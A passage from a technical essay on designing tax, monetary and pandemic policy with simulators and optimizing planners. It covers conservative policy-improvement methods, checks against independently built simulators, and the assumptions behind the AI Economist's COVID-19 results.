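Unlike an answer that a reward model has scored, a tax can get worse after the government adopts it, because people learn to avoid it. Maier and colleagues describe a similar feedback in recommendation systems, which change the behaviour of the users they are meant to predict. A curve plotted before adoption can reflect this effect only if the agents in the held-out simulator can learn the same ways of avoiding the tax.

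Early stopping also relies on the early rounds being fairly safe, but even the shortest possible search would have chosen the alternating tax.

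## Keeping the new rule close to current policy

Besides stopping the search early, a designer can restrict where the planner searches, either by keeping the new rule near the current one or by penalizing each departure from it.

### Why the current rule is a useful anchor

The status quo rule, r₀, is the one rule whose real results the government can observe. The real gain from replacing it with a new rule r is

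W(r) − W(r₀) = [S(r) − S(r₀)] − [e(r) − e(r₀)]

The second bracket is the change in error, which is zero at r₀ and tends to grow as r moves away from it. *Safe Policy Iteration* applies this idea to reinforcement learning, where value estimates made under one policy are a good guide to another if the two lead to similar distributions of states.

Suppose the designer can put a limit B(r) on the change in error, with B(r₀) = 0. The real gain is then at least

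S(r) − S(r₀) − B(r)

A planner that maximizes this expression can't do worse than the status quo, because r₀ scores zero. Most of the methods below are ways to choose B, and they fail if the true error exceeds B.

Staying close to current policy reduces the potential loss from exploitation but does not rule exploitation out, because the inversion theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also covers small regions. If the simulator's error changes by at most 0.05 per cent of welfare for each percentage point of tax, the simulated gain from a 2-point change can exceed the true gain by at most 0.1 per cent of welfare, compared with 1.5 per cent for a 30-point change.

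### Small tax reforms

Economists judge small tax reforms in a similar way, using an elasticity estimated near the current rate. Suppose a worker earns 50,000 and pays a flat 30 per cent, and the elasticity is 0.4. Raising the rate to 31 per cent would bring in an extra 500 if the worker's income stayed the same. But the share of pay the worker keeps falls from 70 to 69 per cent, a drop of 1.43 per cent, so income falls by about 0.57 per cent, or 286. The state loses about 86 in tax on the lost income and gains about 414 overall.

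The worker loses about 500. Working slightly less has almost no further effect on their well-being, because they had already chosen the hours at which a little more work was only just worth the effort. The reform therefore raises welfare if a unit of public money is worth more than 500/414, or about 1.21, times as much as a unit held by this worker.

The calculation doesn't depend on how people would behave at 60 per cent. For a reform that large, an elasticity of 0.4 predicts revenue of about 24,000 per worker, but if the elasticity averaged 1 between the two rates, revenue would be only about 17,100. Schulman, Levine and colleagues make the same point about learning programs in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). A local estimate has the right slope at the current policy, so a small enough step that improves the estimate also improves the true value, but we can't tell from the estimate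 how small the step must be.

The elasticity must come from the same kind of tax change as the one proposed, since people respond differently to temporary and permanent taxes. It must also cover everything they do to reduce their taxable income, including hiding it. A single elasticity is not enough if taxing one person greatly affects the incomes of others, as it did among the AI Economist's traders.

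### Limits and distance penalties

The simplest method is a hard limit, such as requiring every tax rate to stay within 5 points of its present value in every year. Under this limit, the alternating tax loses its advantage even in the faulty simulator, because the state has to collect tax in both years and saves nothing. The limit must apply to the total change from the current rule. The LLM Economist caps each rate change at 20 points, but several changes in a row can still take the schedule almost anywhere.

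*Conservative policy iteration* calculates how far it is safe to move. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, mix the current policy with a proposed one, so that the program takes the proposed action with probability α and the current action otherwise. Let A be the average advantage of the proposed actions in the situations that arise under the current policy, and ε the largest average advantage or disadvantage in any one situation. The gain is at least

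α/(1 − γ) × [A − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))]

For small α, the benefit grows in proportion to α, but the possible harm grows in proportion to α². The harm arises because new actions lead to new situations, where the proposed policy may do badly. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and values are scaled to the same range, a step of α = (1 − γ)A/4R guarantees a gain of at least A²/8R. With R = 1, A = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the safe α is 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

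A tax office could copy this by applying a new rule to a random 0.25 per cent of its audit decisions. The formula does not cover moving every tax rate 0.25 per cent of the way to its new value, which is a different kind of change.

Schulman and colleagues extend the result to other changes by subtracting a distance penalty. The planner maximizes

L(new) − C × D, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

L is the local estimate of the new policy's value, D is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation, and ε is now the largest advantage or disadvantage of any single action. If the advantages are exact, repeating this step never lowers the true value. But with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, C is 3,960, so a divergence of only 0.001 gives a penalty of about 4 when the highest possible value is 100. The researchers found that such a penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical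 method instead sets a hard limit on the average divergence. This worked well in their experiments, but it doesn't have the same guarantee.

Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that popular algorithms based on these methods estimate values with neural networks, so the original guarantees often fail. They restore a limit on the possible loss at each step by using value estimates that can't exceed the true value. The proof still uses the real transition probabilities.

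For public policy, that assumption is the main difficulty with all three methods. If the advantages come from a faulty simulator, the methods guarantee only that welfare improves inside the simulator. KL divergence is also a poor measure of the distance between tax schedules, because it is infinite whenever the new schedule sets a rate that the old one never used. Measuring the distance in percentage points is more practical, but the designer then has to estimate how quickly the simulator's error grows with that distance.

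### Penalties for model uncertainty

A distance penalty treats every departure of the same size alike, although the data may support some much better than others. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, penalize uncertainty directly. At each simulated step, their method replaces the reward r with

r − λu

where u is an upper limit on the model's error for that situation and action. If u limits the error in next-step probabilities and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the theory sets λ = γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, λ is 9, and an error limit of 0.01 at every step costs 0.9 out of a maximum value of 10.

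If u is an upper limit everywhere, the penalized value never exceeds the true value. The chosen policy's true value is also at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the total uncertainty the other policy accumulates in the model. The policy that produced the data accumulates little uncertainty, so the new one should be nearly as good or better.

In practice nobody knows u, so Yu and colleagues train several models and use the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. The penalized method beat the unpenalized one it was based on in 11 of 12 sets of recorded data from simulated robots. On the twelfth, it scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for a program that imitated the data. The theorem about doing nearly as well as the recorded behaviour may not hold when the estimate of u is wrong.

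The penalty allows useful departures from the data. When the researchers used recordings of a robot running to teach it to jump, the penalized method scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a stricter penalty. They label a situation-action pair "known" only if they can guarantee that the model's error is below a threshold. Any simulated run that reaches an unknown pair moves to a state called HALT and receives a reward of −κ at every later step. A policy's value in this pessimistic model can't exceed its real value, apart from the error allowed in the known region and in the starting conditions. But the method may miss a very good policy that soon reaches unknown pairs. In a tax simulation, households would receive the worst possible score from the moment they entered circumstances the data don't cover.

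Robotics researchers still use such penalties. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the one from MOPO to train controllers for real robots. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a robot trained without a penalty earned more reward inside the learned model but visited more uncertain states. Larger values of λ lowered the reward in the model and brought it closer to the reward in a separate test simulation.

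*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty often perform worse when those estimates are inaccurate. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) adds that uncertainty is a good sign of error only if the model is flexible enough to represent the truth. Refitted copies of the alternating-tax simulator would all share its error, so a penalty based on disagreement among them would be zero. A limit on the distance between tax rates would still have worked, so there is good reason to use both the penalty and the limit.

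### Keeping current behaviour where data are thin

Another approach is to change only decisions backed by plenty of evidence. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often each action occurs in each situation in the data. If the count is below a threshold, their method, SPIBB, keeps the current policy's probability for that action. It optimizes the probabilities of the other actions freely.

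With probability 1 − δ, the new policy's true value falls short of the current one's by no more than

4V/(1 − γ) × √[(2/N) × log(2·X·K·2^X/δ)] − simulated gain

where V is the highest possible value, X the number of situations and K the number of actions. The theorem assumes that X and K are finite, that the designer knows the current policy, and that the environment which produced the data will stay the same.

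With 10 situations, 3 actions, γ = 0.9, V = 10 and δ = 0.05, reducing the first term to 1 takes about 4.5 million observations of each pair that the method is free to change. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the data needed for such guarantees as substantial. Designers therefore usually choose a much lower threshold and rely on experiments. Laroche and colleagues ran their experiments 100,000 times and looked at the worst 1 per cent of results as well as the average. A looser version of the method may use a rare action less often than the current policy does, but never more often. It has no guarantee, but it was even safer in these tests.

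*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applies the same idea to one-off decisions, such as whom to treat. Its program can leave cases to the baseline, and it recommends the new policy only if a statistical test shows an improvement. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the rate of wrong approvals stayed at or below 5 per cent.

These methods suit rules that officials already apply in varied ways, such as rules for choosing which firms to audit or which jobseekers to send on a course. They are much less useful for a national income tax. If everyone on the same income has always paid the same rate, the count for any other rate is zero, and SPIBB returns the current tax.

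Another problem is that people may respond to a new policy by changing their behavior. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) uses the same fallback in games with several players, but it calculates each player's improvement against the other players' existing strategies. That calculation would not account for a new tax giving taxpayers a reason to change their strategies.

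### Restricting how complex a rule can be

An older remedy limits the complexity of plans instead of their distance from current practice. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare a planner that exploits errors in its model to a statistical model that fits noise in its data. They prove that if the planner may choose only from a restricted set, the real value it loses compared with the best possible plan is at most

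(best plan − best plan in the set) + 2 × (largest model error on any plan in the set)

The factor of 2 is there because the model may overestimate the chosen plan and also underestimate the best one in the set. Enlarging the set can only reduce the first term and increase the second, so a medium-sized set may well be best.

To test this, the researchers trained a model of a lunar-landing game on 40,000 recorded episodes, then trained controllers inside it. They varied the controllers' size from 1 to 2,000 hidden units, the building blocks of a neural network. Scores in the model kept rising with controller size, but performance in the real game fell beyond about 250 units.

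The paper tests two other restrictions. One makes the planner take some actions at random. The other, which Nan Jiang and co-authors proposed in 2015, makes it discount the future more heavily than the designer does. In small random environments, a moderate amount of either worked best, and the ideal amount fell as the data grew.

In tax design, the planner could choose three rates instead of seven, or only rates that rise with income. But the alternating tax has only two rates, so requiring a simple rule can't replace keeping the rule close to current policy. Heavier discounting can even make exploitation more likely. The refundable surcharge described earlier collects money now and repays more three years later, so it scores better when the planner gives the future less weight.

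### An invented example: a penalized top rate

Suppose the top rate of tax is 40 per cent, and that raising it by x points increases simulated welfare by 0.1x − 0.002x² per cent. Judging by refits of the simulator and its past forecasting errors, the designer expects a typical error of u = 0.04x. The planner maximizes

0.1x − 0.002x² − λ × 0.04x

| λ | Chosen top rate | Simulated gain | Real gain if overstated by u | Real gain if overstated by 2u |
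|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 1.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 55% | 1.05 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2.5 or more | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the simulated gain by only 0.20 points and reduces the typical error from 1.0 to 0.6 points. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the gain by another 0.60 points for the same reduction in error. The designer should choose λ before seeing the results. Otherwise, officials could adjust it until the planner proposed the rate they already wanted.

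The outcome also depends on how the error grows with distance from the current rate. If a good local estimate of the elasticity makes the error negligible for very small changes, u might be closer to 0.0016x², which gives the same error of 1.0 at 25 points. With λ = 2, the planner would then raise the rate by about 9.6 points instead of 5. The planner would make some change for any λ, however large, because the gain grows faster than the penalty near the current rate.

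### Bad current rules and distant improvements

All these methods can protect a bad status quo. A guarantee of doing no worse than the current rule is worth little if that rule does serious harm. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* with a choice between two slot machines. The data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. The models' predictions differ roughly ten times as much for the second machine as for the first, so a planner with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first, even if the second pays out every time.

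Their alternative has no penalty. The program maximizes its average result over all the models that fit the data, and it learns from what happens as it plays. It tries the second machine briefly, then stays with whichever seems better. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. On 33 standard datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor.

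There is less reason to stay close to the current rule when it is bad and the government can reverse a mistake quickly. But a government may need years to see what a tax has done, and firms that have moved abroad may not return. If another region or an earlier decade had a better rule with well-recorded results, the designer can stay close to that rule instead.

A planner that stays close to current policy may also never find a much better rule far away. One way to address this is to take many small steps and collect fresh data after each one. Each step then starts from the updated policy, and the new data extend the range over which the simulation is calibrated. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove that keeping each update within a set distance of the current policy produces steady improvement, even when the program learns its own model of the environment. Their program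 matched or beat strong alternatives on 57 Atari games.

Video games supply new data within seconds, but moving the top tax rate from 40 to 65 per cent at 2 points a year would take more than 12 years. Small reforms are also hard to evaluate. Halving a reform roughly halves its effect, and measuring the smaller effect with the same relative precision takes about four times as much data. If people expect the rate to keep rising, they will bring income forward each year, as British company owners did with their dividends. The data will then show that rush instead of the lasting response. Kydland and Prescott's repeated refitting sometimes settled on a poor rule for a related reason.

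Small steps also can't reach some good rules. Suppose that replacing five benefits with one would save money, but merging only two would mean paying for a new office while keeping most of the old ones. A cautious planner would never take that first step because it makes things worse. If the full merger does well in the simulator, that is a reason to try it in one district, where the government can observe the result before committing the whole country.

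## Testing the rule on independently built simulators

Even a rule close to current policy can appear to improve welfare because of a mistake in the simulator. Researchers can look for such a mistake by freezing the rule and testing it against the status quo rule in a held-out simulator built by other people. They let the agents there adapt to each rule, then compare the results using the original welfare measure.

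The designer has to freeze everything the rule needs to run. Some interest-rate rules, for example, respond to an inflation forecast that comes from a model. *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 2001) took a rule designed in one model and tested it in another. The rule's loss was 3 per cent above a benchmark when the second model supplied the forecasts, and 32 per cent above it when the first model did. A government that adopts a rule also adopts its forecasting model, so the 32 per cent figure is usually the relevant one.

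### What independence has to cover

A held-out simulator can reveal only the mistakes that it doesn't share with the planner's simulator. Suppose two simulators each misrank a new rule against the status quo 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 94 per cent of cases. If shared assumptions make both wrong 12 per cent of the time, that figure falls to 86 per cent. If they share every mistake, it is 80 per cent, the same as using one simulator. The real figures for an optimized rule are probably worse, since the planner's search tends to select rules that exploit the first simulator's mistakes.

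Simulators can share mistakes in several ways.

| What the simulators share | A mistake that would pass the test |
|---|---|
| Builders | The same judgement about which responses are too minor to include |
| Code | The same bug |
| Data | The same gap in the calibrated range |
| Behavioural theory | The same missing or exaggerated response |
| Language-model family | The same reaction to a phrase or a persona |

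Separate code could by itself have exposed the blood-type error in the American lung simulation, because a second team would have had to program how donors and patients were matched. It would not have exposed the flaw behind the alternating tax, which was in the behavioural theory.

### The evidence from monetary policy

The best evidence on this kind of test comes from central banking, because economists have built many competing models of the same economy. An interest-rate rule is a formula that sets the short-term interest rate, usually based on inflation and the *output gap*, which is the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain.

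Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, used four models, including one from the Federal Reserve's staff and a multi-country model by the economist John Taylor. They favoured *first-difference rules*, which move the interest rate up or down from its previous level. A first-difference rule optimized in one model came very close to the best available results in each of the other three.

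Each rule had therefore passed three held-out tests, but all four models assumed rational expectations, meaning that people correctly understand how the economy works and what the rule will do. The economist Thomas Sargent suggested that the agreement might mainly reflect how similar the models were. In *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, Levin and Williams (2003) report that first-difference rules typically made the economy unstable in a model by Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson, in which people form expectations from past inflation.

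Levin and Williams then chose three models that differ on exactly this point. In the forward-looking model, inflation and output depend on what people expect and have no momentum of their own. The backward-looking model is the one by Rudebusch and Svensson. The mixed model has rational expectations, but habits and slowly changing contracts give spending and inflation some momentum. The rule sets the interest rate i as

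i(t) = ρ·i(t−1) + (1 − ρ)·π(t) + α·π(t) + β·y(t)

where π is average inflation over the past year and y is the output gap. The coefficient ρ determines how strongly the rate depends on its own previous value. The optimizer chooses ρ, α and β to minimize a loss,

L = Var(inflation) + λ·Var(output gap) + φ·Var(change in interest rate)

The table shows how far each rule's loss exceeds the lowest loss possible in each model, for λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. With these weights, the actual loss in the United States was about 125 per cent higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s, so Levin and Williams regard an excess of 25 or even 50 per cent as satisfactory and one well above 100 per cent as unacceptable.

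| Rule optimized for | ρ | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 1.5 | 4% | 48% | unstable |
| Mixed model | 0.9 | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Backward-looking model | 0.1 | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Average loss in all three | 0.6 | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Worst loss in all three | 0.9 | 27% | 10% | 89% |

The first rule fails because it relies on people looking ahead. When ρ is above 1, a rise in the interest rate leads to further rises unless inflation or output falls. People who expect those rises cut their spending at once, so most of the rises are never needed. In the backward-looking model, people react only after the rises have occurred, and the full effect takes years. By then the rate has moved much too far, and each swing is larger than the last.

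The rule with the lowest average loss does acceptably in all three models used to design it. Levin and Williams then tried it, unchanged, in five further models. Its excess loss there ranged from 5 to 52 per cent, compared with 12 to 26 per cent in the original three. They call the results reasonable but not stellar. The test was not completely independent, because Levin, Williams and their co-authors had used four of the five models in earlier studies of similar rules.

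Success also depends on the welfare measure. If the central bank cares about inflation but not output (λ = 0), the average loss is at least 57 per cent above the lowest possible, and no simple rule does well in all three models.

### Simple and complicated rules

In the 1999 study, Levin and colleagues report that complicated rules barely outperformed first-difference rules in the model they were designed for and typically did poorly in the others. Rules with 12 coefficients, tuned to one small model, came fairly close to the simple rules in the Federal Reserve's model but fell far short of them in Taylor's.

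In the 2003 study, however, simple rules with three coefficients failed in other models about as badly as fully optimal ones. Optimizing over several models at once helped, and extra coefficients then had little value. The average excess loss was 17 per cent with either three or six coefficients, because the details that improve a rule in one model differ from those that improve it in another.

A simple rule can also leave out an essential variable. Levin and colleagues tested rules that respond to forecast inflation and ignore the output gap. In one model, ignoring the output gap raised the loss by only 2 per cent when the central bank put a third as much weight on output as on inflation. The best such rule used a forecast 18 quarters ahead. In the other three models, the same rule allowed *multiple equilibria*, in which inflation can rise just because people expect it to. A designer with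 only the first model would have had little reason to reject the rule.

### An archive of held-out models

Designers of monetary rules can now borrow held-out simulators instead of building them. The Macroeconomic Model Data Base is an archive of published models that run on a common platform, so a researcher can compare one rule's effects across many models. Its *MMB release 3.4.1*, from December 2025, contains 169 models, including eight new ones covering energy and trade. A companion archive of epidemic models, which could be used to test pandemic rules, was announced in 2021.

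The archive contains fewer independent models than entries. Four of the eight new entries are two models, each entered twice with a different price index in the interest-rate rule each time. Other models extend the same earlier model. The shared platform makes results comparable, but a fault in its software could affect every model.

Recent studies with many models tend to support cautious rules. *Beyond one-size-fits-all* (Dück and Verona, 2025) reports that interest-rate rules designed to work across a broad range of models respond much less aggressively than rules designed for one. It also finds that ignoring uncertainty about the model leads to large losses in performance, while guarding against it leads to fairly small ones. *Robust design of countercyclical capital buffer rules* (Hecker, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the extra capital that banks must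 hold when credit grows quickly. Its twelve models often implied conflicting policies, but cautious rules worked across them.

### Average score, worst score and worst regret

When no rule is best in every simulator, the designer needs a way to combine the scores. The designer can use the average score, the worst score, or *regret*, which is the difference between a rule's score in a simulator and the best score any rule on the menu achieves there. In this invented example, the scores are gains over the status quo as percentages of welfare.

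| Rule | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C | Average score | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 3 | −4 | **3.0** | −4 | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | **4** |
| Timid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | **1** | 9 |

Each method picks a different rule. The bold rule has the highest average only if simulator A gets at least 27 per cent of the weight, with the rest split equally between B and C. If the planner optimized the rule in simulator A, the score from A is the least trustworthy of the three, and the designer should leave it out. The moderate and timid rules would then tie for the highest average, at 1.0.

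Judging rules by their worst score can give too much influence to a simulator in which every rule does badly. In the Levin and Williams study, the mixed model has high losses under any rule. Minimizing the worst loss instead of the average reduces the loss in the mixed model from 22.5 to 21.5 but raises it in the backward-looking model from 12.7 to 21.5. Regret avoids this problem because it is measured relative to the best score achievable in the same simulator.

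Regret has a different weakness because it depends on which rules are on the menu. Suppose someone adds a fourth rule with gains of −5, −5 and 10. Nobody would adopt it, but it raises the moderate rule's worst regret to 10, so the timid rule now has the lowest worst regret, at 9. The designer should therefore fix the menu and the method of choosing before seeing any scores. Choosing by worst score makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to reverse.

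### When simulators disagree

If the planner's simulator ranks a new rule above the status quo and a held-out simulator ranks it below, one of them has the order wrong. It may be the held-out simulator, in which case the test rejects a real improvement.

The unstable interest-rate rule could be such a case. The backward-looking model is the kind that Lucas criticized. If a central bank followed a published rule for ten years, people would probably learn to anticipate it. But the forward-looking model is doubtful too, because critics argue that real inflation has more momentum than it allows. The failure shows that the rule depends on foresight, but it doesn't show how much foresight people have.

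An analyst should first check for mundane explanations, such as the two simulators using different units, applying the rule at different times of year or measuring welfare differently. Running the status quo rule in both and comparing the results with historical data will expose many of these problems.

The next step is to find which setting of the rule causes the trouble. Levin and Williams do this by measuring *fault tolerance*. They move one coefficient at a time away from its best value and record how quickly the loss rises in each model. With λ = 1, the losses rise slowly over wide ranges, but ρ must stay below about 0.75 to be safe in the backward-looking model. A lower ρ raises the loss only slightly in the other two models, so a central bank can choose a lower ρ without deciding which model is right. The method can miss problems that arise only when two coefficients change together.

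Two rules in the results table show how sharp such a limit can be. The rule for the mixed model and the rule with the lowest worst-case loss have the same three coefficients when rounded to one decimal place, but in the backward-looking model the first has an excess loss of 581 per cent and the second 89 per cent. A rule this close to the limit is a poor choice even if it passes the test.

Sometimes no compromise between the models exists. When λ = 0, the best rule in the forward-looking and mixed models barely responds to the output gap, while the best rule in the backward-looking model responds strongly. The analyst then needs evidence about the behaviour that the models represent differently. For example, if two tax simulators give different results for the alternating tax because only one lets workers postpone their pay, records from Britain's dividend reform are more useful than a third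 simulator.

A designer can also give more weight to simulators with better records. In *All models are wrong but all can be useful*, Deák, Levine and colleagues (2025) weight three models by how well a combination of them would have forecast the economy. The more usual method assumes that one of the models is true and tends to give it all the weight. One of the three leaves out financial problems such as costly bank lending. It forecasts well on average, but the other two do significantly better in recessions. Deák and colleagues also point out that a rule may do well in every model except the one that fits the data best, so counting the models in which it passes can mislead. Lucas's warning about good forecasting records applies to these weights too.

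### How a held-out simulator wears out

A held-out simulator becomes less useful as a test when designers use its scores to choose among rules or decide when to stop searching, because the optimizer's curse then applies to those scores too. The final test therefore needs a different simulator.

Testing one change at a time can make the held-out simulator unreliable as a check even faster. Suppose a tax schedule has ten optional features, all worthless in reality. The simulator wrongly adds 0.2 per cent of welfare for some and subtracts 0.2 per cent for the others, with equal probability. The team tests the basic schedule, then each feature separately, and keeps the features that raise the score. After 11 tests, it has kept five features on average, for a false gain of 1 per cent. The team has optimized against the held-out simulator by hand, even though the planner never used it.

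Repairing the team's simulator can also make the held-out simulator less useful as a test. If a rule fails because the held-out simulator includes tax evasion, the team should add evasion to its own simulator. The two then share that part of the agent model, so testing on the held-out simulator can no longer reveal a mistake in that part.

Published models may have already lost some of their value as independent tests before the rule is run on them. Economists know which kinds of rule do well in these models, and a language model acting as the planner may have been trained on papers that report this.

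The following precautions make a held-out simulator last longer.

1. Give it to someone outside the design team, who runs the tests and keeps the code private until the decision.
2. Fix the number of tests before the search begins, and log every one.
3. Use the cheaper checks first, such as retraining the agents and changing the time step, so that obvious failures don't use up a test.
4. Report as little as the team needs. If the custodian had said only whether each feature added at least half a point, none of the ten would have passed.
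5. Once the team has learned why a rule failed, treat that simulator as part of the training set.
6. Keep one simulator for a single final test, and publish the result whatever it is.

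## Tracing a simulated gain to particular assumptions

When a rule fails in a held-out simulator, the analyst still has to find out which assumptions about people made it look good. The basic method is to replace an assumption with a plausible alternative, rerun both the new rule and the status quo rule, and see how much of the gain remains.

### Testing the rule or choosing it again

After changing an assumption, an analyst can test the rule the planner already chose or let the planner choose a new one, and the results can be very different. In the earlier top-rate example, raising the rate by x points increased simulated welfare by 0.1x − 0.002x² per cent, so a planner with no penalty chose a 25-point rise. Suppose the 0.002 reflects how much high earners cut their reported income, and the correct figure is 0.004. The 25-point rise then gains nothing, but a planner that optimized again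 would choose a 12.5-point rise and gain about 0.6 per cent.

For a government about to adopt the 25-point rise, the relevant result is the gain of zero. Getting the gain of 0.6 would require a different rule. Optimizing again is more useful for deciding what to measure. If changing one number moves the chosen rate from 65 to 52.5 per cent, it is worth collecting better data on that number.

Munson, Dey and Mak (2026), in *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems*, offer a statistical test for whether the best rule might depend on an assumption θ. If welfare has the form

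f(r, θ) = g₁(r) + g₂(θ)

then changing θ raises or lowers every rule's welfare by the same amount, so both the gain and the best rule stay the same. The test compares a statistical model of this form with one in which the rule and the assumption can interact.

They applied it to Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents harvest and trade two resources on a grid. In their version, one resource causes pollution, and the planner sets two taxes and a cap on harvesting. The interaction was significant for the pollution rate and for how much agents need to consume, whether the goal was survival, average welfare or equality. It was significant for the minimum resources agents start with only when the goal was average welfare.

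The best rule can stay the same even when an interaction is significant, because an assumption could double every rule's welfare without changing their ranking. A non-significant interaction is weak evidence that an assumption is harmless, since each test used only 40 combinations of settings, and even those took about 11.5 hours to simulate.

### The pandemic study

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa et al., 2021) applies the AI Economist's training method to COVID-19 in the United States. The simulated agents are 51 governors, one for each state and one for Washington, D.C. Each picks one of ten levels of restrictions and can change it at most once every 28 days. The planner is the federal government. Every 90 days, it sets a direct payment of up to about $55 per person per day.

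In each state, a standard epidemic model moves people from susceptible to infected to recovered, and restrictions reduce transmission 29 days later. Unemployment depends on past changes in restrictions. The researchers fitted these responses to records of restrictions, deaths and unemployment up to November 2020, and used December's data to tune the fit. On held-out data from early 2021, the simulator accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in unemployment and 35 per cent in deaths.

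Each government's welfare is

F = αH + (1 − α)E

where H is a health index that falls with deaths, E is an economic index that rises with output, and α is the weight on health. The researchers scaled both indices so that keeping everything open gives H = 0 and E = 1, and closing everything gives the reverse.

They simulated both the learned rules and the real policies for the period from March 2020 to April 2021. The learned rules were stricter at the start and relaxed sooner. They led to considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Federal welfare was 4.7 per cent higher than under real policies, which is a change in the index F, not in national income. Welfare was also higher in 33 of the 51 states. Federal payments averaged $35 billion, compared with $630 billion under real policies.

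Trott and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and do not endorse using the learned rules. Salesforce, the company behind the study, likewise says in its post *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* that the simulations are not designed to inform real policy.

### Assumptions that could produce the gain

The payments are low largely because of how the study counts money. Each dollar paid out adds a dollar to a state's output, but the federal index subtracts the cost of borrowing it, which is at least a dollar. Payments therefore can't directly raise the federal economic index, even if they keep households fed and housed. They help the federal score only by making governors more willing to impose restrictions. If this is a mistake, it is mainly in the welfare measure, so it could cause reward hacking even if the simulated governors behaved realistically.

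The payments also depend heavily on the weight given to health. When Trott and colleagues multiplied the federal ratio α/(1 − α) by four and retrained the rules, payments rose from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion. Welfare was again higher than under real policies. But this result comes from the retrained rules, so it doesn't show how the original ones would do if the government cared more about health.

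The researchers inferred the weight α from each government's actual policy. They assumed that the policy was already the best point on a trade-off curve between health and the economy, E = (1 − H)^x, and found the α that would make this true. For example, a state that scored 0.5 for health and 0.7 for the economy would get an α of about 0.42. The simulated gains in 33 states suggest that many real policies were not the best available in the simulator, which casts doubt on the inferred weights.

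Another assumption is that restrictions reduce transmission in a straight line:

transmission = slope × restrictions + intercept

Moving from 10 to 20 per cent of full restrictions therefore has the same effect as moving from 80 to 90, and the same effect on the 300th day as on the first. If banning large gatherings achieves most of the reduction in transmission, a very strict start will look better in the simulator than it would be in reality. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that people may also comply less with a second round of restrictions.

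Representing restrictions as a single number also hides differences between them. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Pangallo, Aleta and colleagues, 2023) models the New York area with separate industries. In the simulation, closing only customer-facing businesses, instead of all non-essential ones, led to 4 per cent more deaths but 36 per cent less unemployment. A planner that can only adjust the overall level of restrictions could not find that option.

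The comparison also gives the learned rules information that the real governors didn't have. The rules start in March 2020, but the researchers trained them in a simulator fitted to data from the whole year, with vaccines arriving on a known date. The gain also requires all 51 governors to act as the trained agents do, since the federal government controls only the payments.

### Reading the rule's weights

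Trott and colleagues deliberately used a simple form of rule that people can inspect. The probability that state i chooses restriction level j is proportional to

exp(Σ o(k)·W(k, j) + b(i, j))

where the sum runs over k, o(k) is an input such as the number of infections, W(k, j) is a learned weight that all states share, and b(i, j) is state i's own leaning towards level j. If an input's weight is 0.5 higher for level 2 than for level 8, each one-unit rise in that input multiplies the odds of level 2 relative to level 8 by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

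Most of the weights make sense. The rule tightens restrictions as infections rise and loosens them as more people recover or get vaccinated. But it also loosens them strongly as the time index rises, whatever the state of the epidemic. The researchers note that time may be less meaningful than measures of health or the economy, and suggest that a designer might reduce or remove the weight on time.

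The time index may help partly because vaccination always begins on 12 January 2021 in the simulator. A rule that loosens restrictions by date would tend to loosen them on schedule even if the vaccines were six months late. An analyst could remove the time index, retrain the rule and compare the gains to see how much depends on the calendar. If the gain remains, the designer should use the version without the index. The same comparison can expose some of the timing artifacts described earlier.

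Weights are harder to interpret when inputs move together. Time, recoveries and vaccinations all rise during the epidemic, so training could shift weight from one to another with little effect on the restrictions chosen. A small weight on time therefore wouldn't prove that time is unimportant. Sensible weights also can't show that the simulator is right, because a rule can respond sensibly to a badly modelled epidemic.

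### The perturbation grid

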